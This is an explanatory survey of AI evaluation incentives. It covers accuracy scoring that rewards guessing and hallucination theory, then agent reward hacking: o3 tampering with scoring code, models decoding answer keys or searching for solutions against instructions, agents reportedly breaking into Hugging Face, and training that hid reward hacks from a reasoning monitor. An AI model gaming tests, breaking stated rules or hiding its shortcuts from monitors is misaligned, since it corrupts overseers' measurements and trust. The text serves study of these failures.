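In the same month, Arena also launched AutoEval, an automated system that uses a reward model trained on past votes to rate new models within an hour. Arena trained a version on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. This is strong evidence that AutoEval predicts votes for models whose developers had not optimised against it. If developers used such a predictor to choose among thousands of candidates, they would apply the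 kind of optimisation pressure under which reward models have failed before.

In June 2026, Arena began ranking agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, by their behaviour as well as by votes. One measure, steerability, recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model could earn credit only by first making a mistake, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn it. In September, Arena changed the measure to score every turn it could judge.

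## 2025–2026: scoring rules that reward confident guesses

Raters tend to prefer confident answers, and tests with answer keys can also reward unfounded confidence. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know the answer therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by saying so, because guesses are occasionally right.

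A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In May 2025, researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such answers in two steps. Pretraining leads models to make false statements even if the training text contains none. Later training fails to remove them, partly because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing. Nature published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which adds an experiment.

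### From judging statements to writing them

The first step links writing valid statements to telling them from false ones. A model that cannot tell the two apart will sometimes write false statements.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. They then define a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples are valid outputs drawn from the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random from E. A language model can do this task without extra training if one reads its probabilities as verdicts. It counts as labelling an output valid when it gives that output a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. For every language model,

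err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model produces an error, and err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that it labels wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous outputs, so |V|/|E| is small when far more outputs are wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model produces outputs that it labels valid and how often those outputs appear in the training text.

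The proof deals with two kinds of wrong label. The first is an error that the model labels valid. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the classification examples, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The second is a valid output that the model labels an error because it has a low probability under the model. If the training text often contains such outputs, a calibrated model must also produce low-probability outputs often. These must be mostly errors, because at most |V| of them are valid and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

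Suppose a model has never seen a particular person's birthday, and text about such people always gives a date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid outputs, the right date and "I don't know". If the model spreads its probability evenly over the dates, each gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. This is wrong for the half of the examples that show the right date, so err_iiv is 0.5. No output exceeds the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 2/364, or 0.995, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.997.

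A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but this text never contains that answer, so the model's δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. On facts that nobody could work out, a model can avoid errors only by being miscalibrated in this sense.

Pretraining, however, tends to push δ towards zero. Suppose the probabilities of all the outputs labelled valid were multiplied by a factor s, and all probabilities were then rescaled to add up to 1. At s = 1, the next-word loss rises or falls at a rate of exactly δ as s changes. Unless δ is zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, and training tends to find such changes.

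### Facts seen once

A model can learn spelling patterns from other words, but it can't infer one person's birthday from another's. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. This is an extreme case of models doing better on common words and numbers than on rare ones.

The reason comes from an estimate devised by Alan Turing. Suppose 20 per cent of the birthday statements in a training text concern people whose birthday appears only once. The next statement then has about a 20 per cent chance of concerning someone whose birthday has not yet appeared, because single mentions indicate how often the text introduces new people. A calibrated model gives dates for such people as often as the text does, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating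 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the unseen birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. This is equivalent to drawing them before training, because the model cannot depend on dates that were not in its training text.

With N training statements, of which a share sr are single mentions, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

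err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, |E| is 364. If N is 100 million and sr is 20 per cent, the two middle terms subtract about 2 percentage points, which leaves a lower bound of about 18 per cent minus δ. If N were 1,000, they would subtract more than 100 points and the bound would be useless. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly above sr, so the bound cannot be improved much when N is large.

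Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation with simple models that choose each word from the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films and varied how often each fact appeared. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. This is compatible with the theory because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it.

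They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some of the training examples, in some cases as few as 5 per cent. This cut hallucination by up to 40 per cent without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. The bound therefore describes a drawback of calibration, and a developer may choose to give up some calibration to reduce hallucination.

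### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Developers do try to remove false statements after pretraining, and they have reduced them considerably. The second half of the argument concerns how they measure success. Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, then

expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

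Abstaining scores 0. The list of plausible answers is finite and includes the right one, so at least one answer has a chance of being correct, and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining. Guessing a thousand birthdays scores 2.7 points on average, compared with 0 for abstaining every time.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks that featured on influential leaderboards in June 2025 or were leaderboards themselves. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The grader is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help and 5 or 6 to a fair one with factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

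The traditional remedy is to subtract L points for each wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile if

p − L(1 − p) > 0, which means p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold t, which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. A test that gives t points for abstaining and nothing for an error leads to the same choices. Some national examinations, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such rules.

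### Two OpenAI models under three penalties

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the preprint, gives figures for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The small reasoning version of GPT-5 got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on 52 per cent. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. Subtracting L points for each error gives these scores per 100 questions:

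| Penalty L | GPT-5 thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than the newer model, although it made almost three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 per wrong answer reverses the order. The newer model could have matched o4-mini's accuracy by guessing on the 52 questions it declined and getting two right. With a penalty of 1, even the newer model scores worse than a model that never answers.

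Neither model had been told about a penalty, so the table does not show how they would have behaved under one. Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of stating the scoring rule when they reran SimpleQA. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent of questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6 per cent. When the prompt said that only right answers earned credit and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2 to 1.5 per cent and its accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent, above o4-mini's 20.2. The original difference in accuracy therefore came more from o4-mini's greater willingness to guess than from greater knowledge.

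### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues use the term "open rubric" for a question that includes its scoring rule. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on open-rubric versions of all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree.

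| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | The same, with the check | Score at L = 1, rule stated | The same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the scoring rule was stated, the check helped at every threshold. But at a threshold of 0, the researchers used a different check, which picked the better of the two answers and never abstained, so the experiment did not test the same method under all four rules.

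When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 to answers given without a stated rule, the check still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule in the prompt also let the model adjust, which raised its score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18.

With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 per cent of the attempted answers were right, even though the prompt had made answering worthwhile only above 75 per cent confidence. This is good evidence of overconfidence on short factual questions. No model was trained under the new rules, so the experiment does not show how much changing the leaderboards would reduce hallucination.

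### How later training affected calibration

A model can abstain at the right moments only if it can usefully estimate its chance of being right, and pretrained models often can. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after RL. The pretrained model was well calibrated, meaning the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D closely matched how often those options were right. After training that included human feedback, the match was worse.

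The training objectives may be the reason. Next-word loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match actual frequencies, whereas a reward for right answers is highest when the model always chooses the most likely option. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three related versions of the model Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example replies, both trained with next-word loss, were better calibrated than the third, which was also trained with direct preference optimisation.

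The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested chat models only in that format and so could not separate its effect from that of training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) states that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

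### Rewarding accurate confidence

One remedy is to have the model state its confidence and score that statement. To calculate expected calibration error, a common measure, evaluators group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 for half its answers and gets 60 per cent of those right. It states 0.5 for the rest and gets half of those right. Its error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.15. A model can bring this error close to zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, even though this doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

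The Brier score is harder to exploit. It is (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability of being right is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Lower is better, and the expected score is lowest when q = p. A rule that gives honest probabilities the best expected score is called a proper scoring rule.

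Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the two goals in a method called RLCR, which uses the reward

y − (q − y)²

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 0. One might fear that models would learn to give answers they know to be wrong and admit it. But the expected reward works out as

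p² − (q − p)²

The expected score is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. That score is p², so it is largest for the answer most likely to be right. Other proper scoring rules can favour a wrong answer. If the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome replaced the Brier term, an answer with an even chance of being right and an honest stated confidence of 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. An answer that was certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, would earn 0, which is higher.

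Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model did not always have the information needed to answer. Ordinary RL, which rewarded only right answers, gave an accuracy of 63.0 per cent and a calibration error of 0.37, compared with 62.1 per cent and 0.03 for RLCR. On six other datasets, ordinary RL raised the calibration error from the base model's 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21 and was slightly more accurate.

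An error of 0.21 is still large, and these results come from a single small model. But they show that accuracy and calibration don't have to conflict in RL. A calibrated number also lets users set their own thresholds, whereas a penalty fixed during training sets the same threshold for everyone.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead rewards models for answering "I don't know". The size of this reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

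### A reward that made silence free

Accuracy scoring gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer, so models guess. The reward in Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment had the opposite effect. It counted citations, legal jargon and length but not verdicts, and accuracy collapsed as the model stopped giving them. Citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer and legal terms from 0.09 to 1.08. During training, the average reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while a separate correctness score that was not used as a reward stayed near zero.

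Sahoo and Shenk prove that leaving out the verdict is an optimal response to this reward, provided a model can write equally lawyerly text with or without one. A bare "Answer: Yes" would earn about −1.1, against an average of about 1.0 late in training, so a short correct answer would need a correctness bonus of more than about 2 points to compete. The proof concerns only the reward, so it does not establish why the verdicts disappeared in training.

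The citations became more numerous but no more trustworthy. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the trained model produced 12 case names, all of which passed an automatic format check. One, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times. Another, "Bowers v. Hardy", resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Only a search of a case database could establish which cases were genuine.

### Can a model exploit the penalty?

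A score that penalises errors is also a proxy, and a model can raise it by answering too little. Sahoo and Shenk's figures show how misleading such a score could be. Before training, the model was right in 50.0 per cent of cases, wrong in 40.0 per cent, and gave no verdict in the remaining 10. After training, the figures were 7.2, 3.7 and 89.1 per cent. If missing verdicts count as abstentions and score zero, a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer makes the score fall only from 10 to about 3.5. With a penalty of 3, the score rises from −70 to about −4, a large apparent improvement in a model that now rarely gives a correct answer.

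Testing models at several stated penalties for wrong answers makes the score somewhat harder to game. At a penalty of zero, a model that never answers gets no points, and at a penalty of 9, one that always guesses is likely to do very badly. To do well at every penalty, a model must both know the answers and recognise when it is likely to be wrong. Publishing the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered would also help, because anyone could then recalculate the score with a different penalty.

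No single penalty suits every use, because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with an invented weight limit for a lift. They also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that responds well to explicit rules may still guess too freely in ordinary conversation. A scheme with only three outcomes (right, wrong and "I don't know") also leaves out other ways to express doubt, such as hedging, omitting a detail or asking what the user meant.

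### How far the theorem reaches

The validity bound holds for any model, but it implies many errors only if δ is small. That is a reasonable assumption for pretrained models but not for the chatbots people use, because later training has disturbed their calibration. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know". Their claim that hallucination persists in finished models therefore depends on their argument about scoring, which the theorem does not prove.

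The theory is also limited by how it defines truth. In Kalai and Vempala's earlier version, from 2024, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could contain. Under that definition, *Innovation* (2026) explains, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The later version lets the theorist decide which outputs are errors, but assumes that the training text contains none. Real text does contain errors, and the theorem doesn't cover hallucinations that come from repeating them.

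Models have often invented references, even though most titles appear in several places because authors publicise their work. The account of facts seen once therefore does not explain these errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of publications. They give a similar explanation for failures to count letters. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

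### Incentives or architecture?

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two explanations for hallucination besides the statistical one. The first is that raters prefer answers that agree with them. The second is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no computable model can match a computable truth on every possible input. The proof rules out a model that is always right, but a model that may decline to answer doesn't have to be always right to avoid hallucinating.

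Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether. They argue that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, only continues patterns in text and cannot detect that it lacks a fact, so no reward could teach it when to abstain. In their experiments, an external program prevented all false answers by checking claims against a structured database and forcing the model to abstain.

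That result shows that outside checks can work, but it does not rule out that a model has some information about its own reliability, and the SimpleQA rerun suggests that it does. GPT-5-mini was right on 43 per cent of the questions it answered when it was not told to guess. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred and got about 6 more right, a success rate of roughly 9 per cent on those extra questions. If its answers to the other questions stayed about as good, it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case when they argue that incentives cannot supply a missing fact.

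*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested incentives more directly by putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, saved at different stages of training. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8 per cent before post-training to 56.7 per cent after it. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained versions but not in the three pretrained ones, a difference of 47.8 points. A control that asked for equally long answers showed that length alone did not account for this.

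Naboulsi had also registered a prediction before the experiment that post-training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting. The data did not support this, even after he added three more versions. Models trained to follow instructions may also supply citations simply because someone asks for them. On whether the reward is to blame, Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and he notes that proving it would require changing the reward during training. The wider argument has the same weakness. The mathematics shows that accuracy scoring favours guessing, but nobody has yet measured how much of the hallucination in leading models it causes.

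### Have the benchmarks changed?

The leading benchmarks show little sign of having changed their main scores. In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense wrote that most benchmarks still give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. They also looked at the published reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave calibration results, which OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 in 2023. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

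Some evaluations are partial exceptions. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, its main score. Calibration error does not measure hallucination, since a model that gave only wrong answers and stated zero confidence in each would have a calibration error of zero. Kalai and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for every wrong answer.

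Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want leaderboards to add a column for calibration, and reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in the method. Most existing benchmarks already score whether each answer is right, so they would only need to add a confidence figure for each answer. For long, open-ended answers, researchers have not yet agreed on what counts as correct or how to measure confidence.

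## 2025–2026: agents that raise their score without doing the task

A penalty for wrong answers can discourage guessing, but only if the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. Reliable grading became harder to guarantee once models worked as agents, running commands, editing files and searching the web over many steps. An agent may be able to find the answers to its own test or change the software that records its score. Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting how it is calculated instead of doing the task as intended. Researchers often call this cheating, whether or not they think the model intends anything.

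Reinforcement learning on automatic checks can teach this behaviour. In an invented example, honest work on a programming task passes the tests 20 per cent of the time, and exploiting a flaw in the tests passes 90 per cent of the time. If the model uses the flaw in a share q of its attempts, its average reward is

0.2(1 − q) + 0.9q

In the simplest kind of training, a single adjustable number sets the log-odds of using the flaw. The slope of the average reward with respect to that number is

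q(1 − q) × (0.9 − 0.2)

The slope is positive for any q between 0 and 1, so training makes the exploit more common. The slope is 0.007 when q is 1 per cent and 0.175 when q is 50 per cent, so this happens slowly at first and then quickly. A model can't learn the exploit if it never tries it, but access to files and the web gives a model many more things to try. The difference in brackets is largest when honest work rarely succeeds, so training favours the exploit most strongly on hard tasks.

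### o3 and the visible scoring code

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published by the evaluator METR in June 2025, is an early account of such behaviour. It describes several models but concentrates on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. Its program returned an answer that the scoring software had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that it appeared to run almost instantly.

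An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, METR's general set of tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and did so in every run of one of those tasks. On RE-Bench the model could read all the scoring code, which made the code easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to try. But the RE-Bench tasks used different software and may also have been harder, so METR could not say how much the visible code mattered.

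Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of these cases. After o3 proposed one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted.

METR also tried adding instructions to one task, and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results. o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs both with the original wording and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 70 per cent with an instruction not to reward hack, and 95 per cent with a request to use methods the designer had probably intended. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

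o3 earned no reward during these tests, so METR infers that it had learned to cheat during training and then did the same on similar tasks.

### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

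| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows how much the treatment of cheating matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, of which three succeed honestly, three fail and four involve cheating. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if those attempts are discarded, and 70 per cent if they count as successes. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so these tasks could be beyond the horizon, exactly on it or well within it, depending on how cheating is counted.

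According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the test's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

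Counting attempts where the model cheated as failures assumes that it would have failed without the exploit, and discarding them assumes that it would have done about as well as on its other attempts. Researchers can test these assumptions by giving the model the same tasks again with cheating forbidden.

### Tasks passed and tasks solved

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The agents could search the web, where people had published solutions. The researchers checked every transcript and distinguished the pass rate, which counts every success, from the solve rate, which counts only successes without signs of cheating.

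They ran each task with no rule about cheating, with a plain instruction to solve it legitimately, and with a severe warning that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

| | No rule | Plain instruction | Severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Tasks passed | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Tasks solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

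Without rules, more than a third of the successes involved cheating. The rules reduced cheating and raised the share of tasks the models solved honestly by 8 to 10 percentage points, so some models had cheated on tasks they could do.

The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 19 of the 23 tasks with no rule, but only 8 of them honestly. With the plain instruction it solved 20, all honestly. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks through chance, so chance is much too small to explain a difference of 12. GPT-5.5 also passed 19 tasks with no rule, 15 of them honestly. Counting only honest solves in that condition would make GPT-5.5 look almost twice as capable as Opus 4.8, yet with the instruction GPT-5.5 solved 17 tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 20. Subtracting the successes that involved cheating shows how much of its score a model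 earned, but it can badly underestimate what the model can do.

The study's title is somewhat stronger than its evidence. One model did not try to cheat in any condition. The first condition also gave agents a search tool without telling them not to look for solutions, so searching for solutions inflated the score but broke no stated rule. The results under the severe warning are better evidence about rule-breaking. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating, and in seven cases across all models the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

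Instructions also changed how the models cheated. From the first condition to the last, the number of tasks in which agents looked up solutions fell from 161 to 25, while the number in which they searched the test's own files and settings for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that never searched those files and settings when there was no rule did so under the severe warning.

The severe warning cut attempts to cheat by about three quarters on average, whereas METR's instructions had hardly affected o3. The effect varied between models. Opus 4.8's attempts fell from 65.2 per cent of tasks to none, but Qwen3 Coder Next's stayed at 17.4 per cent in all three conditions. An instruction is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but evaluators have to check its effect on each model.

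### When the benchmark is at fault

An agent can also get an undeserved score without breaking any rule. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, therefore look at the whole test procedure. Their audit, HackDetect, uses a language model to establish whether a benchmark made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a file of answers but makes no use of it doesn't count as a case. Where a comparable score without the shortcut exists, they calculate the inflation as

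G = S_exploit − S_intended

They could do this in only five cases, where G ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gap came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission, so the score was wrong even though the agent had no strategy. In another case, the task was to work out from data which variables caused which others. The data listed causes before their effects, and a method that relied on this order scored 0.639 instead of 0.018.

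The smallest gap, 0.447, comes from Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems based on published papers. Agents often found the paper and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the paper averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, so copying may not account for the whole gap. None of the five figures is an average over a whole benchmark, because Shao and colleagues could calculate G only where a suitable comparison existed.

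They also measured how often misleading scores occurred in 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. Scores were misleading in 67.0 per cent of successful runs on Frontier Science and 66.7 per cent on AutoLab, a test of system optimisation and research tasks for which they had only 36 runs. The share was at most 21.7 per cent in every other set of runs, and zero in five. For some benchmarks they examined only runs that already looked suspicious, so those percentages do not apply to the benchmark as a whole.

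The audit makes errors. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, it found 29 of the 38 cases of copying and raised two false alarms. If it missed cases at a similar rate throughout, the true share on that benchmark was above 67 per cent.

### Looking up the answers

BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts online, so banning searches would make no sense. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking a test, identified the benchmark and decoded its protected answers. The Decoder reports that the answer file held all 1,266 answers. According to Rogero, Anthropic found two runs in which the model recovered the answers and sixteen in which it tried and failed.

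The published score barely changed. In corrections to its report on the model, Anthropic identified 11 questions that a team of agents had answered by unintended means. The company blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got 8 right, which lowered the score from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. The episode matters more as evidence that a model can recognise a test without being told about it.

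Looking up answers can affect programming scores much more, though estimates for SWE-Bench Pro vary widely. Rogero cites an audit in which Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, judged that 63 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs had retrieved a known solution. Kouremetis and colleagues cite another audit, in which 18 to 25 per cent of successes by Claude Opus models relied on the project's recorded history. HackDetect found misleading scores in 10.8 per cent of 130 runs, even though these were preselected as suspicious. The audits differed in which runs they examined and what they counted, so none of these percentages means much without those details.

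Blocking one way of raising a score may lead an agent to look for another. Rogero describes how developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, which hosts much open-source code, and found that agents tried to get round the block with other commands. In the most serious incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to find answers to a test they were taking.

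### Does training teach models to follow the grader?

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models cheat more. Of the studies in Rogero's survey, one by Cursor found that they generally did, except for GPT models, and another found the same except for Claude models. A third found less reward hacking in more capable models. Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship. Since greater ability alone doesn't seem to explain cheating, it is worth examining how developers trained the models.

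It is hard to tell whether a model has learned to do what users want or what the grader rewards, because the two usually coincide. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed.

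Let R be the share of programs that a copy writes in a given style. The researchers measured reward-seeking as a difference in log-odds:

gap = logit R(grader prefers the style, users prefer the other) − logit R(users prefer the style, grader prefers the other)

A positive gap means the model favours the grader's preference over users'. The documents have to describe both preferences because a model that learned only the grader's might generalise it to users. As a check, the researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of the three each model had been trained to please.

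They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points during RL that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

In another experiment, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

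| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Documents saying that the grader rewarded completion raised the odds of a broken promise compared with documents saying the opposite. They roughly doubled the odds in the early version of the model and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. The late version could therefore look honest or dishonest, depending on what it had learned about the grader.

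This is good evidence that behaviour came to depend more on beliefs about the grader, but it comes from one model's training. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often, probably because they mentioned honesty so much. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages can't be used as estimates for released models.

Learning to reward hack may strengthen a model's tendency to act on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training on a flawed check may therefore produce a model that looks for what the grader rewards in other tasks too.

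### A penalty that reduced mentions of shortcuts

METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could also train the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The risk is especially clear when the monitor reads the reasoning the model writes before acting.

In a hypothetical example, a shortcut earns 1 point, honest work earns 0.3 points on average, and the model loses 0.5 points if it mentions a shortcut. A shortcut then earns 0.5 points if the model mentions it and 1 point if it doesn't. The penalty rewards the model for not mentioning shortcuts, but either kind of shortcut still earns more than honest work.

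Google found this pattern in a small training run, not part of any model it released, in which it had applied such a penalty to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with it became 26 per cent more common. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

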